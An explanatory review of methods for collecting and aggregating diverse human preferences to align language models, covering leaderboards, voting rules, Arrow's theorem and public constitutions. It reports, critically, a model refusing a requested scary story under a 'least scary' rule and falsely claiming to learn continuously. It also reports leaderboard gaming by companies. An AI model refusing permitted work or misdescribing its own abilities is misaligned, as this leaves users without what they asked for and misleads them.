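Meta also required annotators to know some English, because its instructions were in English and its auditors needed to read the explanations. This excluded many of the people whose preferences are already missing from English-language datasets. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Meta offers subsets covering 2,215 people that are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but it could not balance them on education.

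Zhang and colleagues largely chose the value dimensions themselves. They picked four, including the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and used them to build sample answers. Before the main survey, they asked about 200 people in each country to judge these samples and write better answers if none suited them. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out in what people wrote. A chatbot user may care more about bluntness, humour or how often the model asks questions. The instruction to represent "diverse values" leaves room for such differences, but the researchers measured the gain in coverage only on their two dimensions.

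PRISM and Community Alignment also both measure what people like shortly after reading it, which may differ from what helps them later. For example, a grieving person may welcome a reply that encourages them to avoid their friends for a month. Kirk and colleagues note that some participants wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. Meta's survey is further from real use because people judged replies to messages they had not written, and few of those choosing between religious and secular comfort probably needed comforting at the time.

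### Sites where anyone can vote

Open voting sites avoid that last problem, since visitors ask about whatever they want to know. The best known is Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two unnamed models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the result. It combines the votes into a public leaderboard.

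Chatbot Arena doesn't recruit its voters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that users choose both to visit the site and to vote. Collecting more votes can't correct for either kind of self-selection. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly higher than they had in PRISM. The difference could come from who took part, but Arena's users also asked more about coding and practical tasks, and they weren't paid.

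The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, to collect preferences in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between its launch in October 2024 and February 2026. Visitors are not paid, and after voting they see an estimate of the electricity used to produce their answers. They don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part but leaves the organisers knowing very little about who voted. Schools and universities use the site heavily, which may be why science, technology and education make up about a third of the topics. Termignon and colleagues therefore describe the site's leaderboard as indicative, not as a formal benchmark.

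Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, show how much model rankings can depend on who votes. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and politics, and had each compare two models over at least three turns. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the 28 models scored nearly the same, so a small difference in taste could move one several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to recruited participants and so benefits from doubts about open voting.

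In one study, participants called a tie in 10 per cent of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65 per cent when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary conversation may give people little evidence about safety, and a single vote for the better answer does not show how little they could tell about it.

Leaderboards also give companies a reason to aim for votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 2025 investigation that found some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Arena also showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones, so the makers of closed models received more data. Longer or better-formatted answers can win votes too. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), the ranking changed when researchers adjusted Arena's votes for length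 and formatting, but they couldn't tell whether style had misled the voters or made the answers better.

Arena's voters use leading models for free, and companies pay Arena to evaluate their products. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this paid service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

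## Combining judgements that conflict

Even when well-chosen people vote honestly, a developer has to decide how to combine their votes. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a prompt, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The developer needs an aggregation rule to turn these judgements into one training signal. This rule largely determines whether users will ever see B.

### How a 60–40 split becomes nearly 100–0

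The simplest rule is majority vote. If most of 100 people prefer A to B, the developer records only that A won, so the training data look the same as if all 100 had chosen A. That single label does not limit how far apart training can push the scores for A and B.

If the developer keeps all 100 comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which correctly predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose A. The minority loses out at the next stage, when the developer trains the language model to score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result of that training in an idealised case:

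new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

β is the strength of the optimisation, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are 1.5^β to 1, so the trained model produces A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 5 and 98 per cent at β = 10. If the starting model produces B only 4 per cent of the time, B falls below 3 per cent even at β = 1.

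Neither rule accounts for how much people care. If the 60 would barely notice the difference and B matters a great deal to the 40, B may be better for the group overall. Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer can't detect such differences from one comparison per person, but can from two, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

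### Other uses of the same 100 votes

| Method | Result for the 60–40 split | What the developer needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | Nothing beyond the winner |
| Keeping every rating in one reward model | A almost always, after strong optimisation | Every vote, but not who cast it |
| Training on the spread of ratings | A prediction that 60% prefer A | Several votes on the same item |
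| Modelling individual raters | A prediction of who prefers which | An identifier and many ratings for each rater |
| Jury learning | A or B, depending on the jury | The same, plus any traits used to pick jurors |
| Maximising the worst-off group's reward | A and B half the time each | Several comparisons per rater, and how many groups to look for |
| Separate models for separate users | A for 60 people, B for 40 | Each user's own preferences |

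To train on the spread of ratings, a developer has a model predict the share p of people who prefer A. In the example, the loss is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. With two answers, this is the same calculation as fitting a reward model to all 100 comparisons. The two methods differ in how the developer uses the prediction. A forum could send comments that split people 60–40 to a human moderator. A chatbot could write A 60 per cent of the time and B the rest, so that both views appear. But if it chose at random in those proportions, users would get the answer they prefer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 per cent if it always wrote A.

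The spread also leaves out who disagrees. A moderator may want to give the 40 more weight if they are the people a comment insults. For that, the developer has to model individual raters. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, give the usual form:

P(rating of text i by rater j) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j))

Here h_i and e_j are lists of numbers that describe the text and the rater, φ is a function learned in training, and softmax turns its output into probabilities.

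In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model of this kind for toxic comments and let its users choose whose predicted opinions count. A user specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many matching juries of raters, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median across juries. In the 60–40 example, a jury with seven seats for the majority and five for the minority picks A, while a jury with five for the majority and seven for the minority picks B. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

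Gordon and colleagues used ratings that 17,280 people gave to 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 to 4. On new comments, their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that knowing which person gave a rating helps more than knowing their demographics. The ordinary classifier did particularly badly for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which the full model reduced to 0.65.

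Eighteen volunteer moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit then designed juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable juries, about three-quarters of the seats went to non-white jurors, compared with about a quarter in the original data. These juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. Gordon and colleagues did not show that the new verdicts were better, and probably could not have, since the moderators had chosen the standard of judgement themselves. The "jurors" never saw or discussed these comments. Some seats would also depend on very few people, as the test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men among 11,262 raters. Jury learning makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but leaves that choice to whoever configures the software.

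Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a fixed principle instead, which is to do as well as possible for whichever group the model serves worst:

maximise over models π: [the lowest, over groups u, of the average reward r_u for π's answers] − drift penalty

The software starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The developer doesn't need to know the raters' demographics.

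Suppose each person in the example gets a reward of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. If the model writes A with probability p, the 60 get p on average and the 40 get 1 − p. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the lower of these averages is highest at p = 0.5, so the model writes each answer half the time. It would do the same if the split were 99 to 1, so a tiny group with extreme demands can greatly influence the model's answers. But if a third answer gave everyone a reward of 0.7, the model would write that one every time.

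In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70 per cent of the time when the two groups were equal in size. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, this fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. By the minority's standards, the MaxMin model's answers in one dataset beat the original model's 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary RLHF at ten to one. The majority did about equally well under both. However, GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, on only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20 per cent wanted short text. MaxMin satisfied both groups, but a review can easily be both positive and short, whereas one reply can't satisfy people who want opposite answers about abortion.

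Separate models avoid that conflict by giving each person a different reply. Nobody has enough data to train a whole model for every user, so developers can describe each user's taste as a mixture of a few shared reward models:

r_user = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + …

A few choices can be enough to estimate the weights w. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also doesn't help when people have to share one outcome, such as whether a forum removes a comment.

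### The Munich training experiments

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings from real people. Their raters disagreed on 85.3 per cent of the answers, but this figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people who each picked at random between two neighbouring points would disagree by this measure 75 per cent of the time.

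The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on the toxicity ratings with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the score fell after fine-tuning. The number of unanimous labels is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

| How the ratings were combined | Labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
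| All ratings kept | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's label | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous labels only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings cut toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting, but it also supplied three times as many labels. Ali and colleagues equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't report doing so for this comparison. Dataset size can't easily explain the whole gap, because averaging left one label per answer, as majority voting did, and still cut toxicity 45 per cent more. Unanimous labels may have done poorly largely because there were so few of them.

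Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Averaging also hides dissent, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because, with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, all three could easily differ, and the researchers then picked a label at random. This probably explains why voting did little better than using one rater's label. A vote among 30 people might have done much better.

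The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. The five-point scale cut toxicity about 22 per cent more than a binary one (0.242 against 0.198), but nobody had answered on a binary scale. The researchers created the binary data by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which left less data. A three-point version that kept the neutral ratings gave a reduction of 0.225.

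How ratings were combined seems to have mattered more than who gave them. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping all ratings and majority voting was 0.084. The least toxic model does not necessarily represent raters fairly, however, because those who consider blunt language harmless might find it too timid.

### When disagreement is a mistake

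Keeping every judgement is a bad idea if many of them are errors. An older family of methods, which Xu and Jurgens trace to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, assumes that each item has one correct label and estimates how often each rater gets it wrong:

P(rating | true label, rater)

Such a model would usually treat the minority in the 60–40 split as mistaken, unless they had proved more reliable on other items. That is reasonable for judging whether a drug interacts with alcohol, but much less so for judging whether a joke is offensive.

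Xu and Jurgens divide the causes of disagreement into the text, the task and the rater. Ambiguous wording, vague guidelines and tiredness can all produce different labels from people with the same values. They cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25 per cent of the time. In the data for jury learning, raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but some of the disagreement about toxicity probably comes from raters being inconsistent.

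Gordon and colleagues argue that much disagreement about harassment or toxicity will never go away, because people draw the line in different places. The majority may also sometimes be wrong. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. If the academics outnumbered them, a majority vote would discard the labels of the people who knew the language best.

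Raters can sort out some of these cases themselves if they can talk to each other. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets Wikipedia editors do this when they label changes to articles as damaging or harmless. Each editor first records a label and notes whether their confidence is low. The editors can then discuss the case, revise their own labels and agree on a shared one. The dataset keeps both the shared label and the individual ones.

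Twelve editors labelled 757 changes this way. Disagreement between unsure editors probably meant that the case was ambiguous, while confident disagreement was more likely to mean that they had different standards. For example, one change split a link in two. Some editors called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others said it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was optional.

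Kuo and colleagues compared Wikibench with an earlier system in which one editor labelled each change alone. The two systems gave different labels to 33 of 90 changes. Five other editors then discussed those 33, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the earlier system's. Because Wikibench also uses discussion, this is better evidence that discussion gives repeatable results than that it gives correct ones.

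The new labels also changed which AI tool looked better. Wikipedia's older tool for detecting damage ranked a damaging edit above a harmless one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for its planned replacement. The replacement's developers had found that it did better than the older tool, but they had judged both by which edits had been undone, and editors undo edits for many reasons besides damage.

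Discussion is probably easier among Wikipedia editors than it would be among a chatbot's users, because editors share a purpose and a set of written rules. But discussion can produce agreement for bad reasons. One participant liked hearing a more experienced editor explain why they had reached a different conclusion, which could lead to learning or mere deference. If discussion turned a 60–40 split into 80–20, the 20% who switched might have noticed something they had missed or simply given in.

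### What no rule can guarantee

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its hardest problems arise when there are three or more options. Suppose the developer adds a third answer to the example, B2, a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to B2, and the same 60 people prefer A to both. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against B2, so its average is 70 per cent, higher than A's.

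Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers, if it has enough data and can score each answer freely. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, gives the same ranking. If most people prefer answer A to answer B, adding a near-copy of B that people like slightly less can raise B's score above A's, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Majority-vote labels would keep A on top, since most people prefer it to both B and the copy. Such near-copies are common when developers sample several answers from one model.

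Majority voting has its own problem, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) show in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* with an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Twenty-three people rank three options. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent, so the winner depends on the voting rule. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest victory in the cycle, picks B.

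A developer can also choose an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers would beat this one on average. Halpern and colleagues call this a maximal lottery. For these 23 people, it gives A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent, but in the original 60–40 example it always gives A.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

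1. It works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a consistent overall ranking.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the misspelt copy shows, and majority voting breaks the first, as the circle shows. Conitzer and colleagues recommend relaxing the third condition, which leaves many usable rules.

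Real reward models can break even the second condition. They score every answer with the same set of parameters, so fitting the other comparisons can make the model reverse one on which everyone agreed. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for a simple type of reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the comparisons in training can restore the condition.

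*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results such as Arrow's theorem suggestive but not decisive for RLHF. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes one way around the theorem, which applies when people's preferences follow a pattern. If raters disagree only about length, for example, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences won't form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Cycles become possible again if raters also care about tone.

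Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that the result assumes nobody can compare how much different people gain or lose. A developer could add up scores, such as those from PRISM's sliders, but only if the scores were comparable between people.

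## Asking the public for rules of behaviour

Scores are hard to compare between people, so some developers have asked the public for rules that a model should follow whatever the question. Anyone can read a rule and object to it, unlike the numbers that make up a reward model. But before the public's suggestions can be used to train a model, somebody has to choose among them, reword them and decide what happens when they conflict.

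In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input on technology, asked about a thousand Americans to suggest rules for an AI's behaviour. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the suggestions into a constitution and trained a language model on it. As far as they know, nobody had trained a language model on principles from the public before.

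### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match on race because they depended on the company's demographic data. They had received a lot of spam in pilots, so they invited only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and read news about it in the last four months.

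Huang and colleagues assumed this screening would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people hear of a product than read about it and discuss it, so the screening probably excluded well over 42 per cent of adults.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other participants. They could not discuss the statements. After 30 votes, a participant could add a new one. Altogether they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

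The researchers used their own judgement at five further steps:

1. **Seeding.** They wrote 21 example statements, because people in pilots without examples had been confused. They took seven from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. **Moderating.** They removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, and rewrote some others. This left 275.
3. **Selecting.** They scored each statement by how widely people agreed with it and chose a cut-off.
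4. **Merging.** Three researchers separately combined similar statements and then settled their differences.
5. **Rewording.** They turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

At least nine of the 21 seed statements are in the final constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements. One of them, against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, is there almost word for word. Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But although participants voted for these rules, they may not have thought of them on their own.

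Moderation also removed some real opinions. The researchers deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but a model that can send emails could make such a report, so it would now be useful to know what people thought of the statement.

Merging statements hides how often people raised a subject. For example, ten statements about bias and balance became four. The researchers merged statements because people might have repeated an idea without seeing that someone else had already submitted it. However, they left the repetition in Anthropic's constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times. Constitutional AI draws principles at random during training, so an idea that appears in several principles has more influence on the model.

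### How group-aware consensus works

The researchers selected statements using group-aware consensus, a score that is higher when groups that otherwise vote differently agree on a statement. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the map into groups. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The total of 1,094 doesn't match the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the paper.

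The score for a statement s is the estimated share of each group that agrees, multiplied together:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A score of 1 means that everyone in both groups agrees, and 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. A "pass" vote lowers the score, because the formula counts only agreement. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723. The examples in the table are invented but use the paper's group sizes.

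| Group A (708) agree | Group B (386) agree | Score | Share of all 1,094 who agree | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.720 | 86.5% | No |
| 85.5% | 85.5% | 0.731 | 85.5% | Yes |
| 100% | 70% | 0.700 | 89.4% | No |
| 80% | 90% | 0.720 | 83.5% | No |

A statement with 89 per cent support can therefore fail while one with less support passes. The score is designed to allow this, because a simple count would let the 708 outvote the 386 every time. Each group has the same power to block a statement, whatever its size. Adding groups also makes it harder for a statement to pass. If 90 per cent of every group agrees, the score is 0.729 with three groups, which is enough, but 0.656 with four, which is not.

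The protection covers only the groups the software finds. Suppose one person in ten in each of two groups is blind, and all the blind people reject a statement that everyone else supports. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the statement goes in. A minority can block a statement only if its members vote alike on enough other subjects to form their own group.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length, partly so that the training method would work without changes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold was the "true" one.

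Many statements must have been close to the cut-off, because the median score was 0.70. If participants spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each received about 139, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With so few votes, a score of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.11. Some statements that just missed the cut-off probably had wider support than some that passed.

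Huang and colleagues also measured how divided people were, using 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The score runs from 0, when everybody votes the same way, to 1, when people split evenly. The median was 0.25, which they take as a sign that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". This is too hopeful, because few people will vote against an AI being "good oriented", and those who agree that it should be fair may disagree completely about what is fair. Two of the seed statements were about choosing between the common good and individual liberty, and neither got enough support from both groups. Selecting for consensus favours vague rules, which don't specify what the model should do in hard cases.

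### What the public constitution contains

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on presenting all sides of a question. Its principles include giving easily understood answers and being flexible towards people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not mention specifically. More than half of the public constitution's principles describe what the model should do, such as being friendly, while Anthropic's more often describe what to avoid.

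The public constitution also leaves out some of the principles in Anthropic's own. Anthropic's has four about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds. The researchers included respect for non-Western perspectives among their seed statements, but it isn't in the public constitution. A sample of Americans had little reason to make it a priority, though people all over the world use Claude. Anthropic's last 15 principles are mostly about the dangers of an AI that wants power, has its own interests or resists human control. The public constitution has only a few of these, including one about showing "the least jealousy towards humans".

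Huang and colleagues included each principle independently, so the public constitution contains conflicts. Under one principle, the model should choose the answer most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", but under another it should not choose answers that help with unlawful acts. They left such trade-offs to the model and say that people should have more influence over them in future.

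### Two models that differ only in their constitutions

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts, the number of training steps and the human feedback on helpfulness. They call the two models Public and Standard. The table gives their main scores. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The two lower rows show Elo ratings, a scale from chess, which are based on people's choices between models. An older commercial model, Claude Instant 1.2, is fixed at 0.

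| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Changing the constitution evidently did not damage the model's abilities. The harmlessness gap of 22 Elo points was only just statistically significant, and a lead of that size means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. It is also unclear which model was less harmful, because Huang and colleagues discuss the score as harmlessness, which would favour the Standard model, but label it "harmfulness" in their table.

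The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test whose questions don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a model might read about an old man and a young man and be asked which of them is bad with computers. A biased model answers according to the stereotype. The Public model scored lower for bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability.

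This fits the public's concern with accessibility, but another possible explanation is that the public constitution favours answers that admit uncertainty, which are the right answers to these questions. All nine results also come from one pair of models. Finding out how much the scores vary by chance would have required training several models on each constitution. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle on disability rights that came from this research.

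On political questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the Standard model's were. This held across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the principles on impartiality, which led the model to decline more questions of opinion. Rules from the public can have this effect because people can hold strong political views without wanting a chatbot to repeat them.

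Two of the researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences. When asked if the moon landing was faked, the Standard model declined to give a view, while the Public model said no and explained the evidence. Some other answers show how a popular rule can go wrong:

- Participants had supported a rule that led to "Choose the response that is least scary". The Public model then refused to write a very scary story about death for a user who had asked for one.
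- The public constitution favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked if it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The Standard model correctly said that it could not learn from new experiences.

Probably nobody who voted for these rules had such cases in mind. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, so that they can see how an abstract principle affects it. The researchers chose prompts on which they expected the two models to differ, so their examples don't show how often the models differ.

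### Whether models follow their principles

None of these tests measured directly whether the Public model followed its 75 principles. Huang and colleagues say so themselves. Their example of the model agreeing with a public principle is weak evidence, since they quoted the principle to the model and asked if it agreed. (The principle, about giving information only with high confidence, also came from one of the researchers' own seed statements.)

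In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model with a constitution made its answers fit each principle better, though they used Anthropic's constitution and not the public one. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, using the 58 principles. The original and fine-tuned models then answered the same 300 prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. For each principle, another copy of Llama picked the answer that fitted it better. If it picked the fine-tuned model's answers 50 per cent of the time, that would mean training had made no difference.

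| Principle | How often the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 62.7% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% |
| Friendly response | 25.7% |
| Humanity first | 24.7% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% |

On average, training on the constitution made the model slightly worse at following it. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models learn negative, specific rules more easily than positive, abstract ones. Eight of the ten best results were for principles about avoiding something, and eight of the ten worst were for principles about doing something. However, the lowest score (23.3 per cent, for "ethical sensitivity") was for a negative principle.

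Rules that describe good behaviour seem to be harder to train into a model, which is awkward for the public constitution because most of its principles are positive. But an earlier part of the same study found that positive principles fit people's choices slightly better. The researchers had Llama choose between pairs of answers according to 185 principles and checked how often its choice matched a person's. The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher for positive principles. For example, if a negative principle matched people's choices 55 per cent of the time, a positive one would match about 61 per cent.

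The result may not apply to Anthropic's much more elaborate training. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the model never revised its own answers. They also trained only on conversations about harm, which might well teach a model to sound less friendly. The judge was itself a small model, so its ratings of what puts "humanity first" are hardly authoritative.

The same study casts doubt on the need for 95 ideas. The researchers used statistics to pick 15 principles with little overlap from the 58, and trained another model on those alone. This model followed the full constitution about as well as the first one did (45.9 per cent). It was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and only slightly worse at refusing misuse. A much shorter public constitution, with a higher threshold for agreement, might have worked as well.

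Larger commercial models do better at following published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution. A model may still fail to follow a rule that passed a public vote in some conversations.

### Discussing examples before writing rules

Some of the trouble with the scary story comes from asking people for rules without showing them any answers or letting them talk to each other. In *STELA*, a study led by Google DeepMind, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held a series of discussions about language model outputs with four historically under-represented groups in the United States, and used these to work out what each group wanted from an AI system. They argue that discussing real outputs brings out values that people hold but might not think to state.

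A discussion can also reveal why people object to an answer, which a vote on Polis cannot. If several people say that an answer about their neighbourhood is insulting, a researcher can ask which words they mean and what would have been better. In a national sample, the few people who noticed the problem might be outvoted. A focus group can't show how common a view is, so the two methods would work well together, with focus groups supplying statements for a larger sample to vote on. However, a majority could then reject a rule that matters only to the group that proposed it.

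### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI described pilot studies with about 1,000 people that had influenced some of its changes to the document. A larger effort followed in August, and according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), it involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their opinions in their own language.

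OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. Each prompt came with four answers, three written to reflect different opinions and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers and explained their ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

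To compare these preferences with its rules, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, the model and a typical participant would put about five of the six pairs in the same order, compared with three expected from random guessing.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average therefore depends heavily on which prompts OpenAI chose, and more prompts about sex and politics would presumably have lowered it.

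It is also uncertain how much of the agreement is due to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Its rankings might match people's most of the time even without any rules. Ranking the answers again without the Model Spec would show how much difference the document makes.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules:

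- **Automated.** A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The AI ranker applied each new version, and the software kept changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- **Led by a researcher.** A person read through the participants' preferences and proposed changes. A model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each one.

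The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs that someone was suicidal. But nobody can read a million people's explanations this way. Both methods rely on a model to interpret what people meant, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals were what they wanted.

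### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to accept. They were more willing to clarify a rule than to change a principle, and least likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which users and other companies can't override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", with the same exception, whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording makes it clearer that a user can ask for a speech supporting a particular candidate.

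Many participants wanted to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because a campaign could use this to target individuals on a very large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it, saying it needed more research and better safeguards.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) defends this kind of caution by arguing that people may not fully assess safety risks in a short ranking exercise. That is a fair point about targeted political messages, since one leaflet for one voter looks harmless and the danger comes from producing millions. But OpenAI designed the exercise and lists the lack of trade-offs among the exercise's limitations. It could have explained the risk of mass targeting and asked the same people again. If they had still wanted tailored messages, the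 company would have had to overrule an informed opinion to refuse them.

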